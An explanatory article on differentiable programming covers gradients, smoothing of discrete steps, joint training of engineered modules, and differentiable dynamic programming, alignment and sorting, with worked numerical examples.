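# Differentiable programming: engineered algorithms inside jointly trained networks

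## How an algorithm is made trainable, and what could be lost

Differentiable programming means writing software so that a computer can calculate how the program's output would change if any number inside the program changed slightly. A training procedure can then use this to adjust those numbers from examples. Neural networks, which are built from simple arithmetic units with many adjustable numbers (parameters), have long been trained this way. Differentiable programming extends the method to algorithms that people designed by hand, such as sorting routines, optimization solvers, renderers and physics simulators, so that engineers can connect them to neural networks and train everything together.

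The engineered structure of such a system is the set of steps, equations and constraints that people wrote into it, as opposed to what it learned from data. A module is a part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and intended job. Modules pass intermediate values to one another, such as a depth map or an estimated speed. A hybrid model combines equations written by people with a learned component.

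### Gradients and where they come from

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The procedure repeats this update many times. Gradient methods can handle billions of parameters. One can also search without gradients, by trying values and keeping the good ones, but the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) puts the practical limit of this approach at about ten parameters.

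The gradient is computed with the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change of successive steps and adds the contributions when a quantity reaches the output along several paths. Automatic differentiation software applies this rule to every elementary operation in a program. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The program first runs forwards and stores each intermediate result, and the software then goes backwards from y. The input x₁ affects y through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, so its entry in the gradient is 5.5. The input x₂ affects y through the product, at a rate of 2, and through the sine term, at a rate of −0.284, so its entry is 1.716. A single backward pass computes both entries, and one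 pass would also be enough for a million inputs.

That is why the method scales. The obvious alternative is to change each input slightly in turn and rerun the program, which takes at least one run per input. The backward sweep takes less than six times as much arithmetic as the program itself, and typically two or three times as much, however many inputs there are. In a benchmark by Baydin and colleagues, on a formula from thermodynamics with 50 variables, changing the inputs one at a time took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, and the backward sweep took about twice as long. The backward sweep needs more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results until the sweep uses them. Machine-learning researchers call the backward sweep backpropagation.

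Automatic differentiation also handles loops, branches and recursion, because any run of a program is one particular sequence of arithmetic operations. But the software differentiates only the sequence that the program executed and ignores how that sequence was chosen. For example, a rule might brake a car if its speed exceeds 30. Moving the threshold from 30 to 30.1 changes nothing for nearly every speed, and for the few speeds in between it changes the outcome abruptly. The gradient with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't tune the threshold. Much of the work in differentiable programming goes into handling steps of this kind.

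### The term and its meanings

Blondel and Roulet define differentiable programming as a paradigm in which software can automatically differentiate complex programs from end to end, including their control flow and data structures, so that gradient methods can optimize the programs' parameters. They add that programmers must also design the program so that its derivatives are useful, rather than just run automatic differentiation on existing code.

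The mathematics is much older than the name. Baydin and colleagues trace the backward sweep to work by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and its first fully automatic implementation to Bert Speelpenning in 1980. The blogger bonotake (2019) wrote to the people involved in the name's history for the post *origin of differentiable programming*. In a 2015 post, the researcher Chris Olah compared neural networks with functional programs (programs composed of reusable functions) and wrote of differentiable functional programming; he knew of no earlier use of the idea. David Dalrymple dropped the word "functional" in *Differentiable Programming*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge. He imagined a programmer "sketching a functional structure with the details left to the optimizer", under one objective for the whole program. The phrase became popular in January 2018, when Yann LeCun (2018), in the Facebook post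 *Differentiable Programming*, declared deep learning dead as a buzzword and proposed this one instead.

LeCun admitted that "differentiable programming" was "little more than a rebranding" of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Others use the term more narrowly. *What Is Differentiable Programming?*, a post by Mike Innes on the website of the machine-learning library Flux, described a move away from deep learning's ever larger general-purpose networks and towards smaller models that use what people already know about a problem. Only Innes's sense of the term involves engineered structure that could be preserved or lost.

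### The hope and the doubt

Joint training, also called end-to-end training, adjusts all the trainable parts of a system together by gradient descent on one final loss. The older practice is to train or tune each module separately, which requires a target for each module and may put effort into reducing errors that don't affect the final result. Tao, Tong and Tan (2026) say in their tutorial, *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, that training optimization algorithms end to end improves convergence and solution quality. Glasmachers (2017), who criticizes joint training in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, still counts it as a merit that every learning step serves the final goal.

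Innes hopes to have this without giving up the advantages of ordinary engineering. A robot that learns by trial and error has to learn how the physical world works from occasional rewards, which is slow and takes a lot of data. With a differentiable physics engine, its designers can build in the mechanics before training begins. Hernández, Millerioux and Amigó (2022) make the same point more formally in *Differentiable programming*, where they say that prior knowledge shrinks the set of functions the training procedure has to search. Innes also expects such systems to be easier to interpret, because the parameters of a simulation usually stand for something physical. If a model estimates a friction coefficient along the way, an engineer can check whether the value is plausible. This last hope is the least secure. Hernández and colleagues also favour the approach, but their comparison of the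 two styles lists "direct, intuitive and explainable" as a trait of classical programming and a "high level of abstraction" as a trait of differentiable programming.

Glasmachers doubts that joint training preserves the division of labour between modules. Engineers split a hard problem into parts and build a network out of modules to match. But the loss doesn't specify the role the designer intended for each module, and nothing forces a module to take on that role and no other. It is also hard to check afterwards whether it has done so when the modules are themselves opaque networks.

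Glasmachers used a deliberately trivial task in his experiments. Each module receives one of ten classes, passes it through a layer of only four units and has to return the same class. A single module has 94 weights and learns the task easily. When he chained several modules and trained them jointly, each additional module made training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight out of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations. He then put such modules on top of an ordinary network for recognizing handwritten digits, which on its own classified about 99.3 percent of them correctly. With two modules on top, only three out of ten runs learned to distinguish all ten digits, and with four modules no run learned anything.

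This is evidence that modules can obstruct one another's learning, but it is weaker evidence about large systems in general, since engineers routinely train far deeper networks end to end, and Glasmachers calls his paper a position paper whose central claim remains unproven. Slow or failed runs also don't prove that a module has taken on the wrong role, but the same setup shows how that could happen. Suppose the first of two chained modules swaps classes 3 and 7 and the second swaps them back. The chain's final output is correct and the loss is as low as it can go, even though neither module does what its designer intended.

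### Four routes to a gradient

A module is differentiable if we can compute how its output changes when its inputs or parameters change slightly. There are four main ways to make an algorithm differentiable.

- Differentiate its steps. If every step is smooth arithmetic, automatic differentiation can work through the code as it stands, loops included.
- Smooth its discrete steps. The designer replaces each jump or hard choice with a gradual version, called a relaxation, that has a useful gradient.
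- Differentiate the conditions its solution satisfies. A solver may need a thousand iterations to find an answer, but the answer obeys a short set of equations, and these determine how it shifts when the inputs shift.
- Substitute an estimated gradient. The algorithm runs unchanged, and the designer supplies an approximation, for example by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the response.

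Unlike the other methods, smoothing changes what the algorithm computes. In the simplest relaxation of an "if", Hernández and colleagues replace "if the condition holds, return y, otherwise return z" with the blend a·y + (1 − a)·z, where a is a number between 0 and 1 produced by a network. Gradients now reach the condition and both branches, but the blend can be a value that neither branch would return. For example, if y steers a vehicle to the left of an obstacle and z steers it to the right, then a = 0.5 steers it straight toward the obstacle.

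The maximum of a list of numbers is another hard choice, and many classical algorithms depend on it. Its standard relaxation is

max_γ(x) = γ log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/γ)

where γ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how smooth the result is. Exponentiation exaggerates the lead of the largest entry, so that it dominates the sum, and the logarithm brings the total back to the original scale. The gradient with respect to entry i is exp(xᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/γ). These gradient entries are all positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities of being the winner. (Most machine-learning software calls them the softmax. Blondel and Roulet reserve that name for the smoothed maximum itself and call the gradient the softargmax.) For the numbers 3, 2 and 0 the formulas give:

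| Temperature γ | Smoothed maximum | Gradient for 3, for 2 and for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary maximum | 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.000005 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| 10 | 12.73 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the formula is practically the ordinary maximum, and the two losing entries receive almost no gradient. At 1, the runner-up receives about a quarter of the gradient, so training can correct cases where the runner-up should have won. At 10, the entries receive nearly equal gradients, and the value is more than four times the true maximum. The bounds that Blondel and Roulet give for γ = 1 extend to other temperatures by rescaling. With M entries, the smoothed maximum is at least the true maximum and exceeds it by at most γ log M. Lowering the temperature can therefore make the error as small as desired, but it leaves the losing entries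 with less gradient.

### What may survive training

An engineered algorithm usually comes with properties that its users rely on, and joint training treats these properties in different ways.

An unconditional guarantee holds whatever values training gives the parameters. In Innes's example, a reliable, explicit planner sets a drone's flight path, and a neural network can make only provably small adjustments to it. Suppose the planner's route always stays at least a metre from obstacles, and the network's last step limits every adjustment to half a metre. The drone then stays at least half a metre from obstacles, even if the network is badly trained.

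A conditional guarantee holds only while the parameters stay within a certain range. For example, when gradient descent minimizes ½ax², with a positive, each update multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so it converges for any step size η between 0 and 2/a and diverges above that. A module that runs gradient descent internally with a trainable η keeps this guarantee only while η stays in that interval during training. The designer can make the guarantee unconditional by writing η as 2/a times a quantity that always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but training then cannot reach larger step sizes, even if one would have given a lower training loss.

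Checking each answer can sometimes replace a guarantee about the algorithm. Tao and colleagues ask how close a learned solver's answers come to the true optimum, and they look to duality theory for a way to certify them. Every minimization problem has a companion, the dual problem, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original problem's objective value. If a network proposes a plan with a value of 105 and a dual solution shows that no plan can have a value below 100, the plan is within 5 of the optimum, regardless of how the network found it.

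The remaining property is intended meaning, which is what the designer says an intermediate value or parameter stands for. An engineer who reads a variable called "speed" expects it to hold a speed. No theorem about the output guarantees that it will, and a small example can show this failure.

Suppose a network looks at an image of a car and predicts its speed v. A built-in formula then returns the distance that the car covers in a time t,

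d = c·v·t

where c is a trainable correction factor that the designer expects to end up near 1. The training data contain images, times and true distances, but no speeds. Take a car that travels at 20 metres per second for 3 seconds and covers 60 metres. With c = 1 and v = 20 the formula gives 60. With c = 2 and v = 10 it also gives 60. The loss depends only on the product c·v, so halving every speed and doubling c leaves it exactly where it was. More images do not help, because the network can halve its output for all of them.

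The final values of c and v depend on their starting values. Suppose c starts at 1 and the untrained network outputs v = 10. If, for simplicity, gradient descent adjusts v directly as a single number, then with small steps c² − v² stays constant at −99. The only positive values with that difference and a product of 20 are v ≈ 10.1 and c ≈ 1.97. The distances are then correct, but the variable called "speed" is wrong by a factor of almost two.

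A quantity is identifiable if the training data and the engineered structure together determine it uniquely. In the example, the product c·v is identifiable, but c and v separately are not. Freezing c at 1 forces v to equal d/t, so the only speed that fits is 20. Adding a few direct measurements of speed to the training data would also make v identifiable.

The formula's guarantees hold equally for the pair 2 and 10 and the pair 1 and 20. Doubling t unconditionally doubles the predicted distance, whatever c and v are. The guarantee that the distance cannot be negative is conditional on c and v both being at least zero. Somebody who only needs distances may never notice which pair was learned, but with the first pair, a collision warning that uses v would act on half the real speed.

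Even an identifiable value can be wrong if the engineered structure is wrong. The formula assumes constant speed. If a car instead brakes steadily from 20 to 10 metres per second over the 3 seconds, it covers 45 metres. With c frozen at 1, the only value of v that fits is 15, which is the car's average speed, not its speed at the moment of the photograph.

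## Dynamic programming, from check reading to sequence alignment

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it in order and storing each answer. The standard example is finding the shortest path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (arcs), each with a length. The shortest path to any node is the shortest path to one of its immediate predecessors plus one more arc. The algorithm therefore goes through the nodes in order, compares the path lengths through each node's predecessors, and stores the smallest length and the predecessor that gave it. Following the stored predecessors back from the end node gives the path. Running time grows with the number of arcs, even though the number of paths can grow exponentially. Mensch and Blondel (2018), in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, treat every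 dynamic program as such a search.

In speech and handwriting recognition, engineers call the path search the Viterbi algorithm. It uses only additions and minimums, so gradients can pass through it with little change. Engineers were training neural networks through it in the 1990s.

### A check reader built from graphs

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a system that reads the amount on a bank check. They called it a graph transformer network, because each module takes in a graph and puts out another. A path through a graph stands for one possible reading, and each arc carries a penalty, which is low if the evidence supports that part of the reading. The check passes through five modules:

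1. The field locator finds rectangular zones that might contain the amount and gives each a penalty based on features such as its position and size.
2. The segmenter cuts each zone into pieces of ink and deliberately makes more cuts than necessary. In the resulting segmentation graph, the nodes are cuts, and each arc is a group of neighbouring pieces that could form one character.
3. The recognizer, a neural network called LeNet-5, scores the image on each arc. It replaces the arc with 96 arcs, one for each of 95 printable characters and one for rubbish.
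4. The grammar module keeps only the paths that spell a well-formed amount.
5. The Viterbi module finds the remaining path with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose a check shows 34, and the segmenter has cut the ink into the 3, the left half of the 4 and the right half of the 4. The recognizer reads the first piece as a 3 with a penalty of 0.1, the second as a 6 with 1.5 and the third as a 1 with 0.6. It reads the second and third pieces together as a 4 with 2.5, and the first and second together as an 8 with 3.0. Other characters have higher penalties and don't affect the result. The lowest-penalty path to the first cut totals 0.1, and the one to the second totals 1.6, the smaller of 0.1 + 1.5 and 3.0. At the end, reading the last two pieces together as a 4 gives 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, while reading the last piece alone as a 1 gives 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so the system wrongly reads 361.

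People wrote the cutting rules, the grammar and the path search. Training sets the recognizer's weights and can also adjust the formulas for the other penalties. Whatever the weights, the output is a well-formed amount and no allowed path has a lower total penalty than the chosen one, but the amount can still be wrong.

### Training along the paths

The total penalty of a path is the sum of its arc penalties, so the gradient of the best path's total is 1 for each arc on that path and 0 for all other arcs. The simplest way to train the recognizer is to keep only the paths that spell the correct amount, find the one with the lowest total penalty, and reduce that penalty. Nobody has to mark where each character begins and ends, because the search picks the segmentation.

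LeCun and colleagues warn that this method has a potentially fatal flaw, which they call collapse. Training reduces the penalties on the correct path, but nothing keeps the other penalties high. The recognizer can therefore reach the lowest possible loss by giving every character the same small penalty regardless of the image, so that all readings tie. Fixing the parameters of the recognizer's output layer prevents a complete collapse, but training can still get stuck near one.

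They avoid it by also subtracting the penalty of the best path overall, right or wrong. In the example, the loss becomes 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4. The gradient is +1 for the 4, −1 for the 6 and the 1, and 0 for the 3, which lies on both paths. Gradient descent therefore lowers the penalty of the 4 and raises those of the 6 and the 1. The network learns not to read the right half of a 4 as a 1, even though the label contains only the amount.

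This loss becomes zero as soon as the correct path ties with the best one, so it leaves no margin between the correct path and its competitors. For the check reader, LeCun and colleagues therefore replaced each minimum in the search with a smoothed minimum, which is the smoothed maximum from the previous section with the signs reversed. Every path now contributes, and those with the lowest penalties contribute most. The loss is the smoothed minimum over the correct paths minus the smoothed minimum over all paths, which equals the negative logarithm of the estimated probability of the correct amount. In the example, the three paths have penalties of 2.2, 2.6 and 3.6, and the correct one, with penalty 2.6, gets a probability of 35 percent. The deployed system computes the same probability for its own answer and passes the check to a person if that probability is too low.

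Banks considered a machine worthwhile if it read half of all checks with an error rate below 1 percent. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the new system read 82 percent correctly, made errors on 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. Its predecessor also made errors on 1 percent, but read 68 percent correctly and rejected 31 percent. NCR built the new system into its check-reading machines, which banks in the United States have used since June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of checks per month in one passage and millions per day in others. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks*, by Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio, gives the monthly figure.

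LeCun and colleagues trained only a small subset of the parameters jointly and say this had a minor effect on the result. They attribute the result to a bigger recognizer trained on more data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easy to adjust. Their word recognizer for pen computers is better evidence for joint training. With a dictionary of 25,461 words, it misread 4.6 percent of 881 test words after training on single characters, and 3.2 percent after further joint training on whole words. The second stage also added 3,500 new training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint loss.

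LeCun and colleagues accepted that the individual penalties lost some of their meaning. They chose not to force the penalties to behave like probabilities, partly because a piece of ink may not be a character at all. Only the score of the whole reading has a clear probabilistic interpretation, but in their view a model is no less legitimate if its internal variables lack one.

### Soft alignment of two series

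Path search can also match two series that run at different speeds, such as two recordings of the same word. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs their entries in order, from the first pair to the last. Every entry needs at least one partner and may have several. Each pair has a cost δ, often the squared difference, and DTW finds the alignment with the lowest total. Two series of ten entries each have 1,462,563 possible alignments, but dynamic programming only has to fill a table with 100 cells:

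r(i, j) = δ(xᵢ, yⱼ) + min{ r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j), r(i, j−1) }

The recursion starts from r(0, 0) = 0, treats all other cells outside the table as infinite, and ends with the answer in the last cell. DTW works poorly as a training loss, because its gradient jumps whenever a different alignment becomes the cheapest. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, therefore replaced the minimum with

min_γ(a, b, c) = −γ log( e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + e^(−c/γ) )

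With this change, the recursion computes the smoothed minimum over the costs of all alignments without enlarging the table. At γ = 1, this smoothed minimum is the same operation the check reader uses.

The series (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2) have five alignments. The table uses squared differences as costs and shows each alignment's share of the total weight at three temperatures. The last row gives the smoothed value.

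| Pairs | Cost | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0, 1–0, 2–2 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 24% |
| 0–0, 1–2, 2–2 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 24% |
| 0–0, 1–0, 1–2, 2–2 | 2 | 0.002% | 15% | 21% |
| 0–0, 1–0, 2–0, 2–2 | 5 | almost 0 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 0–0, 0–2, 1–2, 2–2 | 5 | almost 0 | 0.8% | 16% |
| Smoothed value | 1 (DTW) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −13.46 |

At γ = 1, the recursion gives r(1,1) = 0, r(2,1) = 1, r(3,1) = 5 and r(1,2) = 4. The next cell is r(2,2) = 1 + min₁(0, 4, 1) ≈ 0.67. The last is r(3,2) = 0 + min₁(1, 0.67, 5) ≈ 0.12.

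A backward sweep through the table then gives the gradient with respect to each pair's cost, which is the probability that an alignment drawn according to the weights contains that pair. The middle entry, 1, pairs with 0 with a probability of about 0.58 and with 2 with the same probability, so the two pairings are tied. These probabilities add up to more than one because the third alignment contains both pairs. At γ = 10, the weights are so even that the soft alignment gives little information about which entries belong together.

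The example also shows why smoothing helps training. If the middle entry moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the gradient of ordinary DTW with respect to that entry jumps from +1.98 to −1.98, while the gradient of soft-DTW passes smoothly through zero.

Mensch and Blondel extended this to path searches in general, including a smoothed Viterbi algorithm that labels the words of a sentence. However the designer chooses to smooth the maximum, the gradient is the average path under some probability distribution, so each step of the path gets a probability. The logarithmic formula gives every path some weight, while a squared penalty gives many steps a probability of exactly zero, which makes ambiguous cases easier to spot. When they searched text for names of people and places, the squared-penalty version scored slightly higher than the logarithmic one in English, about a point or less lower in German and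 Dutch, and 1.2 points lower in Spanish. The logarithmic formula also has a mathematical advantage, since it is the only smoothing Mensch and Blondel consider that gives the same result whether it is applied at each step or over all complete paths.

Joint training can even make an alignment more accurate. Mensch and Blondel matched recordings of ten Bach pieces to their scores, with a trainable classifier that estimated which note each moment of audio contained. They trained on nine pieces and tested on the tenth, using ordinary DTW for the test so that the result was a definite path. The average deviation from the human alignment was 3.69 when they trained the classifier beforehand and 1.07 when they trained it through the smoothed alignment. The loss in this experiment compared the predicted alignment directly with a human one, so training favored alignments that kept their meaning.

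### The bias of soft-DTW

A distance between two series should be zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Soft-DTW has neither property. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020) proved in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* that when soft-DTW compares entries by squared distance, a series is never its own closest match. At γ = 1, the series (0, 1) has a soft-DTW value of −0.55 against itself and −0.64 against (0.2, 0.8). A network trained with this loss to reproduce (0, 1) therefore learns a flattened copy. The smoothed minimum includes imperfect alignments as well as the best one, and the flatter series has a smaller total squared distance along the imperfect ones because its entries are closer together.

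The correction subtracts half of each series' value against itself:

D(x, y) = sdtw(x, y) − ½ sdtw(x, x) − ½ sdtw(y, y)

This is the soft-DTW divergence. In the example it is 0 for (0, 1) against itself and about 0.07 for (0, 1) against (0.2, 0.8). Blondel and colleagues proved that for certain costs, such as the absolute difference between single numbers, the divergence is never negative and is zero only for equal series. For squared costs, they proved only that the gradient is zero when the series are equal, and the evidence for the other two properties is numerical. On 84 collections of time series, classification was more accurate with the divergence than with DTW or soft-DTW.

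The loss is now widely used. The survey *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026) lists applications of soft-DTW in speech processing, healthcare and geoscience. In *SURE* (2026), a method for training robots from demonstrations, the divergence compares the robot's predicted path with the demonstrated one, so slow and fast approaches to an object can teach the same movement. The divergence there uses the squared distance, which the 2020 proof does not cover. *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) applies the divergence to wear in rotating machinery. All these systems use the alignment only to compute the loss.

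In practice, low temperatures made the backward sweep numerically unstable. *SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch* (Shapira Weber and Freifeld, 2026) presents a software library that fixes this and removes an earlier limit of 1,024 entries per series.

### Speech recognizers and the timing of words

Many speech recognizers train on recordings and transcripts alone, with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short time frame, the network gives a probability to every character and to an extra symbol, the blank. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame and is valid if merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks leaves the transcript. The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all valid alignments. Dynamic programming computes this loss much as it computes soft-DTW.

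The loss only requires the characters to come in the right order, so the resulting alignment doesn't necessarily show when the speaker made each sound. In practice, the networks output each character for one or two frames and the blank for nearly all the rest, a pattern researchers call peaky.

Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, traced the cause to a surplus of blanks in the valid alignments, which training amplifies. For five frames and the one-character transcript "a", the 15 valid alignments contain 40 blanks and 35 a's in total. An untrained network gives these alignments equal weight, so the first training step makes the blank slightly more likely. This shifts weight to alignments with more blanks, and the next step makes the blank more likely still. In a model that ignores the sound, the blank's probability rises from 50 to 72 percent, although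 blanks make up only 53 percent of the symbols in the valid alignments. *DESign* (2025) describes a similar feedback in sign language recognition, where the most probable alignment contributes most to the gradient and so becomes more dominant.

Zeyer and colleagues also proved that the effect can ruin the output. In their example, the input marks which half of the frames belongs to the character, so a perfect solution exists. A simple network that processes each frame separately still converges to outputting the blank at every frame, which gives an error rate of 100 percent. In their analysis, the peaks disappear if the loss corrects for how common each symbol is. Networks that use more context can transcribe well despite the peaks, so users may not notice that the timing is wrong.

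Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, measured the error by comparing a widely used CTC model's alignments with human word boundaries for 11,025 words of clear English speech. In the median word, 67 percent of the frames were blank. The median word start was 33 milliseconds late, and the median end was 26 milliseconds early. Human transcribers of another collection differed by 26 milliseconds on average in where they placed boundaries, so these errors are not large, but both shorten the words. In Malaysian speech collections aligned with the same model, more than 99.9 percent of word boundaries had a gap, and about half had a gap of at least a tenth of a second. A speech detector detected speech at the midpoint of 85 to 92 percent of the pauses. The alignment software's default settings made the problem worse. Other systems then learned from these false pauses to judge when a speaker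 had finished talking.

This is acceptable in some applications. *CTC-TTS* (2026) describes a speech synthesizer whose alignment only has to match blocks of sound to words, and it explicitly does not claim frame-accurate boundaries. Where timing matters, the Montreal Forced Aligner, an older design, does better. It assigns every frame to some speech sound and has no blank, so each boundary is a change from one sound to the next. Zolkepli found it the most precise of the existing aligners he tested.

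Training on human-marked boundaries restores the meaning more directly. *Fully Differentiable Neural Forced Alignment via Soft Dynamic Programming* (Rousso, Cohen and Keshet, 2026) keeps the path search. One network learns to detect transitions between sounds, another learns to identify the sounds, and a smoothed dynamic program combines their scores with trainable weights. All parts train together, each with its own loss, including one on the final boundaries. The system outperformed earlier aligners on hand-annotated English. In a related aligner, *Multilingual Word-Level Forced Alignment with Self-Supervised Representations and Learned Dynamic Programming* (2026), the search also guarantees a minimum duration for every word. Zolkepli dropped the path search and trained the speech recognizer Whisper to write out each word's start and end times, using 47 hours of speech with human-placed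 boundaries in 87 languages. On real telephone calls, its error was 16.0 milliseconds, against 36.5 for the Montreal aligner. Accurate timing thus required people to supply correct times for training, but not the engineered algorithm.

### Learned protein alignments

Biologists align related proteins to find which positions correspond. The Smith–Waterman algorithm uses dynamic programming to find the best-scoring alignment of two sequences, adding a score for each pair of matched amino acids and subtracting penalties for gaps. The pair scores usually come from a fixed table. Petti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end learning of multiple sequence alignments with differentiable Smith–Waterman*, smoothed the algorithm and replaced the table with a trainable network whose scores also depend on neighbouring amino acids. They then trained this module together with models that use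 the alignment, without any correct alignments as examples.

In their first system, SMURF, the alignment feeds a simple statistical model that predicts contacts, the pairs of positions that touch in the folded protein. Training hides some amino acids and the model predicts them from the rest, which is easier when corresponding positions share a column. A preliminary training phase also rewards columns that contain mostly the same few amino acids, and results got worse without it. Across 193 protein families, contact accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, rose by a median of only 0.007 over the same kind of model with a fixed alignment. For 17 RNA families the gain was 0.02. The learned alignments were also more consistent than those from a standard tool, so in this system they remained meaningful as alignments after joint training.

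The second experiment used AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Petti and colleagues picked four proteins whose predicted structures were especially sensitive to the alignment. They adjusted the alignment module to maximize AlphaFold's confidence in its own prediction, ran this 180 times per protein and kept the most confident result. Confidence rose for all four, and the predicted structure improved for three. For one protein, the error fell from 7.62 to 2.66 ångströms.

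The alignments behind these better predictions were nonsensical. The standard alignment kept a pattern shared by the whole family in one place, but these alignments scattered it across different columns, and they aligned nearly identical sequences in completely different ways. Every alignment the smoothed algorithm considered still kept the amino acids in order, but Smith–Waterman guarantees only that order. Which positions get matched depends on the learned scores.

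Petti and colleagues compare these alignments to adversarial images, which are optimized until a recognition network classifies them confidently, even though they look like nothing to a human. For the protein above, they also got most of the benefit more simply, by removing all but the closest relative from the standard alignment, which reduced the error to 2.79 ångströms. The original alignment therefore contained sequences that worsened AlphaFold's prediction, and the optimized one may have helped partly by neutralizing them. *learnMSA2* describes later aligners that keep Smith–Waterman but take the pair scores from language models trained on proteins, with much higher reported accuracy on very dissimilar sequences.

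Petti and colleagues warn against optimizing an alignment through a predictor when nobody fully understands how it uses alignments. They suggest adding a term to the loss that penalizes inconsistent alignments, which might keep the better structures and make the alignments sensible again.

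## Sorting, ranking and discrete choice

A path search can return the path's total cost, which changes gradually as the costs of its steps change. Many other algorithms return a position in a list, the best item, or the best k items (top-k), and these answers change only in jumps.

Sorting puts scores in descending order. If the scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, raising the first by 0.01 also raises the first sorted value by 0.01. The gradient of a sorted value exists everywhere except at ties. Ranking the same scores returns the positions 1, 2 and 3. Raising any one score by 0.01 leaves the ranks unchanged, but if the second score overtakes the first, their ranks swap at once. The gradient of a rank is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the swaps. Route planners have the same problem, because a slight increase in a road's length usually leaves the best route unchanged but occasionally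 replaces it with a very different one.

Gradient descent can use ordinary sorting directly, but it needs some kind of substitute gradient to use ranks. In *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) fitted regression models to data with corrupted labels by sorting the errors and ignoring the largest. Ordinary sorting worked well on all their datasets, and smoothing helped only in some cases.

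### Soft ranks and soft permutations

An item's rank is one plus the number of items with higher scores. The simplest soft rank replaces each yes-or-no comparison with an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)):

rᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ σ((sⱼ − sᵢ)/τ)

Here s stands for the scores and τ for the temperature. The formula compares every pair, so its cost grows with n² for n items. For the three scores above it gives:

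| Temperature τ | Soft ranks | Gradient of first rank to its own score | Gradient of third rank to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.00005, 1.99995, 3 | −0.0045 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.27, 1.73, 3.00 | −1.97 | −0.00001 |
| 1 | 1.66, 1.72, 2.62 | −0.40 | −0.31 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the ranks are almost exact, but the gradient nearly vanishes. At 0.1, the two close scores get a strong gradient and the distant one gets practically none. Training can move all three scores only at 1, where the first two ranks are hardly distinguishable. The right temperature depends on the gaps between the scores, which change during training.

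Some losses also need to know which item goes in which place. A permutation matrix holds this information: each row is a place, each column an item, and a single 1 in each row marks the item that belongs there. Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced NeuralSort, which replaces the zeros and ones with positive weights. Row i is

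softmax( ((n + 1 − 2i)·s − d) / τ )

where dⱼ is the sum of the distances from score j to all the others, and softmax, as before, gives positive weights that add up to one. In the middle row the first term disappears, so the largest weight goes to the item with the smallest total distance to the rest, which is the median. At τ = 1 the three scores give:

| Place | Score 2.0 | Score 1.9 | Score 0.5 |
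|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Grover and colleagues proved that the position of the largest entry in each row gives the correct order at any temperature. But the columns need not sum to one. The third column sums to 0.82, so the soft result contains less than one copy of the lowest score. The amount of computation again grows with n².

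Sinkhorn sorting treats the task as a transport problem. Each score has to travel to one of n evenly spaced slots yⱼ, at a cost equal to the squared distance, and the cheapest plan sends the lowest score to the lowest slot, the next lowest to the next slot, and so on. The soft plan P minimizes

Σ Pᵢⱼ(sᵢ − yⱼ)² + τ Σ Pᵢⱼ(log Pᵢⱼ − 1)

over all matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds it by rescaling the rows and the columns in turn, and T rounds cost about T·n² operations. Every item now counts exactly once, but the largest entries may not form a valid order. At a high enough temperature, 2.0 and 1.9 both have their largest weight in the top slot.

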